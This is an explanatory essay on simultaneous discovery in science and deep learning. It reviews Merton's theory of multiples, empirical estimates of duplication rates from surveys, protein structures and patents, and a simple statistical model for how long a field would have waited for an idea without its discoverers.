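# Simultaneous discovery in deep learning and whether research is replaceable

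## Multiple discovery and the idea of replaceable research

Multiple discovery, or simultaneous discovery, occurs when two or more people or groups independently find the same thing. In deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, two groups often post much the same idea within weeks of each other. Such cases raise the question of how soon someone else would have published an idea if its authors had not. If someone else would have done so within a month or two, the authors were replaceable, at least for that idea. Some researchers draw this conclusion about a good deal of deep learning. Their reasoning is much older than the field and comes from historians and sociologists of science.

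A standard example of multiple discovery is natural selection, the theory that species change because individuals with useful variations leave more offspring. Charles Darwin had held the theory for many years without publishing it when the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay setting out the same idea in 1858. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani puts Wallace about 15 years behind Darwin and notes that both had observed the distribution of species on islands and read Thomas Malthus on population. If Darwin had never taken up the subject, natural selection would probably still have been published around 1858, under Wallace's name. But biologists would not have had *On the Origin of Species*, and nobody can say how long Wallace's essay alone would have taken to persuade them.

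"Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas, lists nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), and sunspots, which four people observed separately in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both described a telephone in 1876 and filed their papers within hours of each other. Ogburn attributed such cases to inventors building on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a steamboat before there were boats and steam engines, and once both existed, someone was very likely to combine them. He did not apply this explanation to every invention. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, and Ogburn admitted that he could not say which conditions had been missing elsewhere.

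### Merton's argument

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, of Columbia University, turned these observations into a theory in papers of 1957, 1961 and 1963. He called discoveries made independently more than once "multiples" and those with only one known discoverer "singletons". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton acknowledged that the idea was not new. He found its ingredients in the work of Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had since arrived at it independently.

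Merton argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That attention may come from a social need or from the science itself, as solving one problem exposes the next. Several investigators who have never met then make the same discovery because they are responding to the same pressures. If one discoverer in a recorded multiple had failed, the discovery would still have been made by another, so each discoverer was replaceable.

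Merton went further and extended this idea from the cases on the lists to the singletons. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) contains the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work. On this view, many singletons are forestalled multiples, which other people were about to discover, or would have discovered in time, had they not read about them first. Ogburn had already seen that once an invention is widely known, nobody has reason to invent it again, so a list of things invented only once would prove very little.

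Evidence for forestalling is scarce because people who abandon a project seldom leave a record of it. The most direct evidence comes from discoveries that were never shared. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, kept many of his findings to himself. They remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. His case is close to the ideal test of a singleton, which would be to withhold publication and see whether someone else makes the discovery. It shows that others made the same discoveries, but not that they made them soon.

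Merton relied more heavily on how scientists behave. They keep quiet about work in progress and publish early to secure a claim, and many are distressed to learn that somebody else has the same result. Descartes asked his friend Mersenne to tell Hobbes as little as possible about his unpublished views. Followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complained in 1828 that the man of science worked in haste and isolation because a competitor might get there first. In Merton's day, American biologists had set up an information exchange partly to spare one another from finishing a manuscript and then finding the work already in print. People who act this way evidently believe that others could make the same discoveries. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

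This haste is suggestive, but it is probably weaker evidence than Merton thought. Scientists usually know who else is working on their problem, so their fears are informed. But coming second is so damaging to a scientist that hurrying makes sense even when the chance of a rival is one in ten. Haste is therefore compatible with both low and high rates of forestalling. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber also examined 264 multiples closely and found that priority disputes had become rarer. Of the 36 cases before 1700, 92 percent led to disputes, compared with 33 percent of those in the first half of the twentieth century. Merton tentatively suggested that scientists were coming to expect others to make the same discoveries. Better records of who published when could also explain the decline.

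Merton rejected the old argument that multiple discoveries make the individual genius superfluous. The subtitle of his November 1961 article in *New Scientist*, reproduced in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (Garfield, 2004), refers to that argument. He agreed that others would eventually have made each of the genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many different scientists to make them all. This makes the great scientist "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". His evidence was that scientists of undoubted genius had taken part in many multiple discoveries, each time with different co-discoverers. A researcher can therefore be very hard to replace over a career even if someone else could easily have produced each result.

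Merton was also more careful about inevitability than some who cite him. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that remain poorly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. He warned that a funding agency that notices a multiple discovery may conclude that all but one of the projects were wasteful, and in future fund only one project per problem. But each team appeared dispensable only because others were working on the same problem, and with a single team the discovery might come much later or not at all.

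### When two discoveries count as the same

A common objection is that historians create many multiples by looking back at several different achievements and giving them one name. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, made this argument about the conservation of energy, which Ogburn and Thomas had listed as a single discovery by five people in the 1840s. Kuhn looked at what each of the pioneers had done and saw the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements of the theory, which others put together soon afterwards, rather than a simultaneous discovery (quoted in Whitty, 2014, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

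The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in 1983. A scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it was part of the work's central message, and not if it appears in a passage whose author attached no importance to it. Patinkin applied the test to the economists said to have anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*, and most of the claims failed. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further and treated discovery as a status that a scientific community confers afterwards. His best example is Gregor Mendel, who wrote about plant hybrids in the 1860s. Brannigan argued that the biologists of 1900, who had a priority quarrel of their own to settle, made Mendel the discoverer of the laws of heredity.

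Ogburn and Thomas knew of the difficulty. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and Harvey's in 1616 seemed too far apart. But they kept the nebular hypothesis, the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. Which cases count as multiples is a matter of judgement, and someone who applies a looser standard will find more of them.

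There are two replies, and both seem to me-free observers of the debate partly right.

One reply, which the mathematician Whitty suggests, is to compare individual theorems and proofs, because they can be matched far more exactly than whole theories. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a founding theorem of computational complexity, which states that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be rewritten as one particular logic problem. Leonid Levin found a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at about the same time, and Whitty thinks that Jack Edmonds, seventy miles from Toronto, would or could have found it too. Even Cook's and Levin's results don't match exactly, but a reader can compare the two statements and see what differs.

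The other reply is that Kuhn's account does little to weaken the claim about replaceability. If many people contributed the pieces of energy conservation in quick succession, then probably no single pioneer was indispensable. But the account does make the discovery hard to date, because an idea put together over a decade has no single moment of arrival. It is therefore unclear what a missing contributor would have delayed.

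It is as hard to establish that two discoveries were independent as that they were the same. Merton tells the story of cocaine as a local anaesthetic. Carl Koller made the decisive experiment on the eye, and Leopold Königstein claimed a share of the credit. By Sigmund Freud's account, he had earlier talked about cocaine with both men, but someone who had only the names and dates might record the case as a multiple discovery. Asking the discoverers may not settle the question either, because people forget what they have read. The statistician W. Allen Wallis thought he had invented a way of numbering the tables in a textbook, then learned that a 1932 handbook had used it and realised that the handbook was almost certainly in his own office. He did not remember opening it but could not rule out that he had.

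### What a list of examples can prove

Even if every entry on the list is sound, it shows only that multiples occur. Ogburn and Thomas did not count the discoveries that only one person made, so their list cannot show what share of discoveries are multiples. Merton and Barber's 264 cases do not help, because they were all multiples.

Merton argues that singletons cannot serve as counterexamples, because publication stops the rivals who would have turned them into multiples. This is true, but if repeated discoveries support the hypothesis and unrepeated ones do not count against it, it is hard to see what evidence could. Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". Pievani adds that we cannot rerun history without the discoverer, and that hindsight makes a chain of accidents look like destiny. Darwin and Wallace reached the same theory, but each had first made a long voyage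 that he might easily have missed. Making progress on this objection requires counting how often scientists in a given field anticipate one another, which sociologists later began to do.

Mathematics offers some reason to expect that the answer varies with the kind of work. Whitty describes multiple discoveries that follow an "unlocking idea", which puts a result within reach of many people at once. Around 2003, three independent proofs of one theorem in algebra appeared, all of which depended on a classification that Peter Kleidman had completed in 1987. Simultaneous discovery is less likely when a result needs advanced methods. In 1977 two sets of mathematicians independently made the same conjecture about colouring networks, which many others could also have made. The proof came only in 1998, in Tom Fowler's doctoral thesis. Fowler used methods that only a small, well-coordinated group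 had mastered, and Whitty considers the chance of a simultaneous proof that year very remote.

### Replaceability as a delay

Much of the confusion about whether a discovery was replaceable goes away if we ask how long its replacement would have taken. Let *T* be when a field got an idea, and *T′* when it would have got the idea if the actual discoverer had not found it. The counterfactual delay is *D* = *T′* − *T*, and research is more replaceable the smaller *D* is. Whether a discovery counts as replaceable therefore depends on the time allowed, since almost all would be replaced within a thousand years but hardly any within an afternoon.

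A multiple puts an upper limit on this number. Suppose group A posts an idea on 1 March and group B, which has heard nothing of A, posts the same idea on 29 March. Without A, the field would have had the idea at most four weeks later. The delay might have been shorter, because a third group could have dropped its own version on reading A's paper. Without B, there would have been no delay. But without either group, the delay could have been several years, and it can't be inferred from the two dates. Small individual delays therefore don't imply a small joint delay, which is another form of Merton's warning about the single grant.

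The limit of four weeks assumes that, without A's paper, B's would have appeared no later than it did and would have found readers. But group B may have rushed its paper out on seeing A's. Merton rejected the assumption that a discovery enters science as soon as it is made, because many go unnoticed until someone makes them again, and a second announcement raises the chance that anyone notices the first. Mendel's entry on Ogburn and Thomas's list shows how misleading the dates can be. His paper preceded the work of de Vries, Correns and Tschermak by 35 years, but on the usual account hardly anyone noticed it until they had reached the same results in 1900. Without Mendel, genetics might have started at much the same time, despite the 35-year gap.

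The opposite case is a discovery that people could have made long before they did. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call such discoveries "postmature" and examine the arguments for counting sexual reproduction in bacteria as one. If people could have made a discovery for years and nobody did, the conditions in Merton's theory were not enough, and the person who finally made it may have saved the field a long further wait. For a singleton, *T′* is never observed, so any estimate of it has to come from a statistical model of how often discoverers turn up.

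### Why the question arises in AI

Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, have a practical reason to care about *D*. A method that makes a system easier to control often also makes it more useful, which increases its capabilities, or what it can do. If faster growth in capabilities is dangerous, the harm from publishing such a method depends on how much sooner publication makes it available. A researcher who is five years ahead of others therefore has much more to weigh than one who expects others to post the same method next month. Safety researchers disagree about which situation is typical.

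Many of these ideas concern language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and can therefore generate text. Prompting means getting a model to perform a task by giving it text to continue, without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A new prompt takes minutes to try, so the release of a capable model can lead many people with access to it to the same idea at about the same time.

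Deep-learning researchers mostly announce their results in preprints, papers they make public before peer review. They usually post them on arXiv, a free online repository that records the day of each submission, so the order of publication is generally known to the day. It is often as hard to tell when a group had its idea, and what its members had heard by then, as it was for Newton and Leibniz. Historians of the calculus had to reconstruct who knew what from letters and notebooks.

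## How often discoveries are made twice

Since the 1960s, several researchers have tried to measure what share of discoveries are made independently more than once. The economist Matt Clancy reviews their attempts in *How common is independent discovery?* and puts the rate at roughly 2 to 3 percent for academic papers and far lower for patents. But the attempts count different things, and the best data support a higher rate for new discoveries.

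### Asking scientists

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists and asked whether another scientist had ever published a discovery of theirs before they could. He reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60 percent said yes, and about a third worried that it would happen to their current work. Clancy gives the exact figure as 63 percent of 1,947 respondents, and 16 percent said it had happened more than once.

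These answers cover whole careers. To estimate the rate per project, Clancy uses the 1.2 percent who said somebody had already anticipated the work they were doing when surveyed. If respondents were on average halfway through a project, and the risk stayed constant, about 2.5 percent of projects would be anticipated before they were finished. This is compatible with the career-wide answers. A scientist with a 2.5 percent risk per project would need about 40 projects to reach a 63 percent chance of being anticipated at least once, which is plausible for someone who publishes a lot.

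The survey's results depend on what respondents considered the same discovery, and respondents could not report rivals they had never heard of. The 1.2 percent figure may also be too low, because scientists who dropped a project after seeing a rival's paper would no longer have counted it as current.

### Protein structures

Structural biology has much better records. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure confidential until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They counted a race whenever a second team deposited a structure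 of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a pair of bound proteins on 27 March 2013. A team in Leiden deposited a nearly identical structure a week later. The Irvine structure became public in June and the Leiden one in August, so without the Irvine team the field would probably have waited about two months longer for the structure.

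Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 percent, and about 2.9 percent of deposits lost a race. Clancy, who used an earlier draft of their paper, gives 2.9 percent as the share of proteins that more than one team found, which is a different quantity.

Neither percentage measures the share of discoveries that are multiples, because the total includes many deposits that could not have been in a race to be first, since the proteins' structures were already public. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), kept only the first structure released in each group of similar proteins. About 7 percent of the 20,434 structures in this sample had been in a race.

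Even 7 percent is probably too low. Hill and Stein left out races where the two structures became public less than two weeks apart, and cases where a journal published both papers side by side, although these are some of the clearest multiples. Their main count also left out teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not deposited a structure when the rival's came out. In a separate analysis of projects with suitable dates, they counted 1,778 teams that lost at this earlier stage and 979 that lost after depositing. If the same ratio held among first structures, about one in five would have had a rival that had at least collected its data. This extrapolation is rough, because some of the slower teams may have wanted the structure for another purpose, and others presumably gave up and left no record.

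The slower teams are close to Merton's forestalled multiples, since they started independently and were still working when someone else published. Those that continued took about 1.4 years longer than the late losers. They tended to add more structures to the paper, and their titles more often referred to a protein's function or mechanism. Someone who read only the published papers would see follow-up work and have little reason to suspect that two teams had set out to do the same thing.

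Losing a race reduced citations less than scientists expected. The second paper received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, or 44 percent of the pair's total. Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, who expected a loss of 59 percent. The biologists also estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication. The actual rate was 3 percent in the full data and 8 percent for similar high-profile projects.

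This weakens Merton's argument from scientists' haste and secrecy, at least in this field. However, the respondents may have been thinking of kinds of overlap that don't show up in the archive, and only 9 percent of the biologists contacted took part.

### Words, citations and patents

Few fields have an archive like this, so other researchers have looked for duplicates among published papers. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) assembled 6,456 papers by people interested in applying evolutionary biology to health. They searched for technical words that first appeared in the collection between 2007 and 2011 and then recurred every year. Five of these words each first appeared in several papers in the same year: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". After checking for shared authors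 and citations between the papers, they judged 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these words to be independent.

Those five words are a small, selected sample. Clancy reports a broader count from the same research. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 percent) had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks this percentage is too high, partly because one author could have written several of the papers.

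A more serious problem is that a word new to this collection seldom represents a new idea. Biologists had been writing about chromatin for more than a century before the word appeared in it. Of the five papers that introduced "triglyceride", one was about the lungs of rats and another about metabolic disease among Samoans, so neither could have replaced the other. The study suggests that separate groups bring in ideas from neighbouring fields at about the same time, but its rate is very weak evidence of how replaceable research is.

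The management scholar Michaël Bikard used other scientists' citations to identify papers that contain the same discovery. When two teams share the credit, later authors tend to cite their papers side by side in the same brackets. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, searched for this pattern automatically and produced a public dataset of 10,927 pairs. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard describes four ways to check how alike two papers are: how often others cite them together, how similar their language is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Bikard also learned that several other teams had started to measure overlapping ideas, and wondered whether the idea of studying them was itself a simultaneous discovery.

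The pairs come from PubMed, an index of 29.3 million biomedical papers, so there are fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers. But the method can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Clancy does not know how many papers qualify, but argues that the rate is well below 3 percent as long as at least one in a hundred does. That threshold seems too low, because if exactly one in a hundred qualified, there would be 3.7 pairs per hundred eligible papers. The rate would fall to about 0.4 per hundred only if one in ten qualified. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses cases where one paper took most of the citations or the second team abandoned its project.

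Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013, the United States generally awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied sooner. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy reports that Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them involved independent invention, they would amount to about 0.02 percent of the 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years.

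Patent rejections give a far higher figure than interferences. Examiners reject applications for inventions that are not new, and they cited about 14 percent of a sample of patents issued between 1999 and 2007 when rejecting later applications. Many of these rejections concern only part of an invention, and Clancy estimates that later applicants reinvented at most 8 percent of patents over a decade. Clancy puts little weight on this number. Some of those applicants may have adapted a patent they had read, and other inventors would have searched the records first and never applied. The estimate is about 400 times the interference figure, though it covers ten years of later applications, while an interference required two claims at about the same time. A gap this large still suggests that the measured rate of reinvention depends heavily on what is counted.

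### Promising results attract more teams

An average rate doesn't help much in judging whether a particular idea was replaceable, because some ideas attract many more rivals than others. Hill and Stein studied this by estimating how important each protein structure would have looked before anyone had solved it. They used facts a scientist could have known at the outset, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of papers already written about that protein, to predict how highly the eventual paper would rank in citations.

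Structures with the highest predictions were in races more than 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 6 percent for those with the lowest. A structure at the 90th percentile was 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than one at the 10th, an increase of about 60 percent. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how important a project appeared. Researchers from several fields expected more competition for the projects that looked more important.

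Clancy describes an earlier version of this work, which compared predicted citations with the number of teams studying a protein. The difference looks larger in that version, and the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Some of those deposits may be follow-up work, so the chance of a race is probably the better measure of replaceability.

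Other evidence supports this. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was often cited were more likely to have lost a discovery to someone else, and Clancy notes that this remained true after allowing for how much they had published. More valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application.

Clancy concludes that discoveries have a lot of redundancy when people can see their importance in advance, and not much otherwise. Most papers are in the second group. Clancy thinks it quite plausible that if a randomly chosen paper had never existed, nobody would have produced the same work within twenty years. Losing almost any one contributor would leave the main lines of scientific knowledge intact but change many of the details. Discoveries that turn out to be important when hardly anyone expected it are most at risk, because so few people were looking for them.

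The direction of this conclusion seems right, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Almost nine in ten of the most promising protein structures still had no rival close to publication. Clancy gets a sharper contrast by assuming, purely for illustration, a 10 percent risk each year that someone else will publish a piece of important work, compared with 2 to 3 percent for ordinary work.

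Hill and Stein's figures probably understate the difference, though. They cover only rivals who had finished, and the predictions account for about 18 percent of the variation in how structures rank in citations. Scientists can presumably predict more accurately than this model which structures will matter. But if their predictions are also only partly right, much important work falls into the category that Clancy considers fragile.

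Competition can also change the date of a discovery. Teams completed high-potential structures more than two months faster than low-potential ones, but at lower quality. Hill and Stein attribute both effects mainly to the fear that somebody else will publish first. With fewer competitors, the remaining teams might have taken longer, so the dates of two competing papers can make either team look more replaceable than it was.

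### Communities cut off from each other

A more direct test would be to split a scientific community in two, stop news from passing between the halves, and see whether each half made the other's discoveries. Clancy reviews research on two occasions when politics divided scientists in a similar way.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the first case, World War I. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. Before 1914, a paper's title was about as similar to the closest title from a future enemy country as to the closest title from its own country. The similarity between the two sides' titles then fell every year until the war ended, and it did not fully recover afterwards.

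If scientists on both sides of the war had been bound to make the same discoveries in the same order, their work should have stayed more alike. But the war itself may have caused part of the divergence by giving each side its own urgent problems. Titles also show only a paper's topic, and two groups can work on the same topic without reaching the same result.

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov developed important results in probability from the 1930s onwards and built a school of mathematicians in Moscow. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, solved the thirteenth of David Hilbert's famous problems and founded a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. By around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years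 and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. He then took it to a Soviet colleague. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

These examples show that a large and able community can miss a discovery for decades. They do not show how often this happened, and Cook and Levin proved the same theorem on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain. Clancy also notes that the number of American mathematics papers, and the citations they received, changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. This may be because the most important Soviet results had already reached the West, or because Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and checking how many had an American equivalent. That would come much closer to measuring redundancy than comparing titles does.

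### What would change the rate in machine learning

None of these counts covers machine learning, and there are reasons to expect that the rate there could be either higher or lower than in structural biology.

One difference is how soon researchers share their results. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication, so two teams can easily finish the same structure without knowing about each other. Machine-learning researchers usually post preprints, which shortens the concurrency window, the period after a first paper appears in which a second group could still finish the same work without knowing about it. Patents give some idea of how much earlier disclosure reduces duplication. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, rather than waiting to grant a patent, later applications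 that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent, according to research by Lück and colleagues that Clancy cites.

Preprints should therefore reduce the number of duplicates that groups complete independently, but they do much less to reduce the number of groups already working toward the same idea. A group that finds its idea in somebody else's preprint may drop the project or turn it into something different, as many structural biologists did. No confidential archive shows what the group had been doing, so these earlier losses are harder to detect in machine learning. Near-ties are easier to see, because a group that has almost finished can post its own version within days, before a journal can reject it for lack of novelty.

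Shared benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems, probably make simultaneous discovery more common. They show everyone where the best methods fail and make the value of an improvement obvious in advance, and Hill and Stein found more races under that condition.

Crowding raises the rate of duplicate discovery only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of ideas they pursue. A protein has essentially one structure to find, but there are many ways to improve a benchmark score, so a hundred groups working on the same test need not produce the same method. Hill and Stein make a similar point about economics, where several papers on the minimum wage can appear close together without making each other redundant. Machine learning probably resembles economics when the goal is a better score. It is closer to structural biology when the result is an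 exact formula, because two groups' formulas either match or don't.

The cost of computing also limits who can make a discovery. Almost anyone can try a new prompt, but only a few organisations can afford to test an idea that requires training the largest models. Those organisations have strong reasons to look for the same improvements, however, and they do not publish everything they find. One of them may repeat a discovery without publishing it, and a count based on papers would then show the discovery as made only once.

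## Estimating how long an idea would have waited

The simplest model of the counterfactual delay assumes that teams reach an idea at random and at a constant rate. Real research is messier, but the model gives exact answers and shows how little we can prove from a pair of dates.

### A constant rate of discovery

If the teams in a field together reach a particular idea at a rate λ (lambda), the wait for the next team averages 1/λ. At a rate of two a year, the average wait is six months. The chance that no team has reached the idea after a time *t* is e^(−λt), so most waits are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. In this model, the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the field has already waited. A field that has gone three years without the idea can expect to wait as long as one that has just taken up the problem.

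Now suppose the field has *n* equally good teams, each of which would reach the idea at rate *r* if it worked alone. Their combined rate is λ = *nr*, so the first team gets there after 1/(nr) on average. Without that team, the other *n* − 1 teams would have taken a further 1/((n − 1)r) on average, which is the expected counterfactual delay.

The delay is much smaller if a team drops out before anyone knows who will win. The expected time to discovery then rises from 1/(nr) to 1/((n − 1)r), a difference of 1/(n(n − 1)r). With four teams and *r* = 0.5 a year, removing the winner delays the idea by eight months on average. Removing a team at random delays it by two months, because three times out of four that team would not have come first.

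Both estimates are correct, but the two-month estimate is more useful to a student choosing a project, who can't know whether she will be first, while the eight-month estimate suits a team that already has the result and is deciding whether to publish. Both estimates shrink as more teams work on the same idea. With ten such teams, losing the winner would delay the idea by less than three months, and losing a random team would delay it by about eight days.

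The model also quantifies Merton's warning about cutting a field to a single project. If none of the four teams stopped on hearing of another's success, they would finish after 6, 14, 26 and 50 months on average. Losing the first team would therefore delay the discovery by an average of eight months, and losing the first two would delay it by twenty.

Real teams are not equally good. If one of the four works three times as fast as each of the others, it will publish first half the time. When it does, its absence would have delayed the idea by eight months, compared with less than five for a slower winner. So the people who publish first are, on average, somewhat harder to replace than the typical member of their field.

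### What one gap can prove

For a real idea, nobody knows *n* or *r*, and usually the only evidence is the gap between two papers. The first papers on scratchpads and on chain-of-thought prompting, two ways of getting a language model to write out its reasoning steps, appeared 59 days apart. If the second group didn't know about the first group's work, this gap is a single observation of the wait for the next team, so the best estimate of the average wait is also 59 days.

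However, a single gap is very weak evidence. The 95 percent interval for the average wait runs from about 16 days to more than six years. If the true average were 16 days, a gap of 59 days or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if the true average were a little over six years, a gap of 59 days or less would be equally rare. Ten unrelated pairs with the same average gap would narrow the interval to between five weeks and four months, but only if they were a fair sample of ideas.

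They would not be a fair sample, because people notice pairs precisely when two papers appear close together. If the second group had needed three more years, its members would have read the first paper long before they finished, and nobody would be discussing the case. To allow for this, suppose that observers notice only gaps shorter than some window *w*. The likelihood of a gap *g*, given that somebody noticed it, is

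λe^(−λg) / (1 − e^(−λw))

The numerator is the ordinary likelihood of a gap of that length, and the denominator is the chance that a gap falls inside the window. When *w* is six months, the rate that best fits a 59-day gap gives an average wait of about 80 days.

The correction from 59 days to 80 also removes the upper limit of the interval. Suppose the true average wait were a thousand years. Hardly any ideas would have a twin within six months, but those few twins would be spread almost evenly across the window, so about a third of them would come within 59 days. A pair selected for being a pair therefore can't rule out a very long average wait, however close together its dates are.

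If the gap is half the window or more, the best-fitting rate λ is zero. A higher rate would make short gaps more likely, so with a gap this long the likelihood keeps rising as λ falls. An estimate of zero means that the pair gives no reason to think the wait was short. The true rate must be above zero, since a second team did arrive.

### What conferences count as concurrent

The choice of *w* matters a lot. Machine-learning conferences offer some ready-made values in their reviewing rules, which define concurrent work so that reviewers don't reject a submission because of a paper its authors could hardly have known about.

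ICML 2026 treated a paper as concurrent if it became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline of 28 January. Authors were welcome to discuss such papers but did not have to. NeurIPS 2026 set a fixed date instead and generally treated papers as concurrent if they appeared online after 1 March 2026, either as preprints or in journals.

NeurIPS has tightened its rule on contemporaneous papers. In 2025, it did not expect authors to compare their work with papers from after the cut-off. In its 2026 handbook, it asks them to cite and discuss those papers and to compare results where feasible. It also counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and says it will give extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous papers.

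Other venues measure the window from peer-reviewed publication. ICLR also allowed two months for 2026, and ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, allows three. Under either rule, authors do not have to compare their work with a paper available only on arXiv, even if it has been online for a year, although ICLR strongly encourages them to cite any such papers they know of.

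These rules set out how far authors must take other people's papers into account. They are a poor test of independence, because a group can read a preprint on the day it appears and still submit within the window. For judging replaceability, the relevant window depends on how fast news travels. It may last only days for a widely discussed preprint and much longer for one that hardly anyone reads.

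The estimate is also sensitive to the window used to collect pairs. With a six-month window, two papers published 59 days apart give an average wait of 80 days. With a two-month window, the same two papers give a best-fitting rate of zero, because the gap between them barely fits inside the window.

### Counting the ideas without a twin

The solution is to count the ideas that had no twin as well. Suppose somebody picks 100 ideas without regard to whether they had twins and finds that ten had one within six months, after 59 days on average. The ten pairs alone suggest a wait of two or three months. But the other 90 ideas each went six months without a second discoverer, and the estimate should include that time. Counting each idea until its twin appeared or six months passed, the 100 ideas add up to about 47 years of waiting, with ten second discoveries. That is a rate of roughly 0.21 a year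 for each idea, or an average wait of 4.7 years.

The exact gaps contribute little to this answer. If *p* is the share of ideas that had a twin within the window, then *p* = 1 − e^(−λw), and so

λ = −ln(1 − p)/w

For *p* = 10 percent and *w* = six months, this also gives 4.7 years. Other values of *p* give very different waits:

| Share of ideas with a twin within six months | Average wait for the next team | Chance that nobody else arrives within two years |
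|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 years | 92% |
| 5% | 10 years | 81% |
| 10% | 4.7 years | 66% |
| 25% | 1.7 years | 32% |
| 50% | 9 months | 6% |
| 90% | 2.6 months | below 0.1% |

If another group would typically have produced the same deep-learning idea less than three months later, about nine in ten ideas should appear in a second, independent paper within six months of the first, unless news of the first paper prevents the second.

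Clancy makes this kind of calculation for science in general, starting with a project that takes a year and has a 2 to 3 percent chance that someone else will publish it first. If the scientist drops the idea and the annual risk stays the same, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 0.97^20 to 0.98^20, or 54 to 67 percent. If the project takes two years and carries the same total risk, the range is 74 to 82 percent. With the 10 percent annual risk that Clancy uses to illustrate important work, 12 percent of ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years.

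The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the duplication rate covers a full year. Hill and Stein found races for about 7 percent of new protein structures, and those races could occur only in the two to six months before a structure became public. With that shorter window, the formula gives an average wait of roughly two to seven years, compared with the 33 to 50 years implied by Clancy's 2 to 3 percent a year. If every protein had the same constant rate, at most about one structure in twenty would remain unsolved after two decades. Structural biology may be unusually crowded, but its figures do not support the idea that most of its results would have waited a generation.

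### Publication stops the clock

The formula works only if *w* is the period during which a second discovery could have happened. Forestalled multiples are censored observations in the statistical sense. A second discovery might have come in the third year, but the first paper ended the observation before then.

An estimate of the wait can be far too long if it ignores how quickly other researchers learn of a published idea. Suppose that 5 percent of ideas are discovered again independently within ten years of publication. If those rediscoveries are spread over the decade, the average wait is nearly 200 years. But if they all came in the first three months, because after that everybody knew the idea, the right window is three months and the average wait is about five years. Machine learning, with its preprints, is probably closer to the second case, so independent rediscoveries could be rare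 even when the rate of discovery is high.

Researchers do sometimes publish late rediscoveries, mostly when the first paper is in a literature they don't read. *Re-inventing Willis* tabulates cases from the mathematics of random growth. Yule described one process in 1925 that Fermi rediscovered in 1949 and Huberman and Adamic in 1999. Simon published a related process in 1955, which Günter and colleagues rediscovered in 1992 and Barabási and Albert in 1999. A case counts as a rediscovery only if the later author reached the same result in the same way, yet almost everything in the table appears to have been rediscovered twice.

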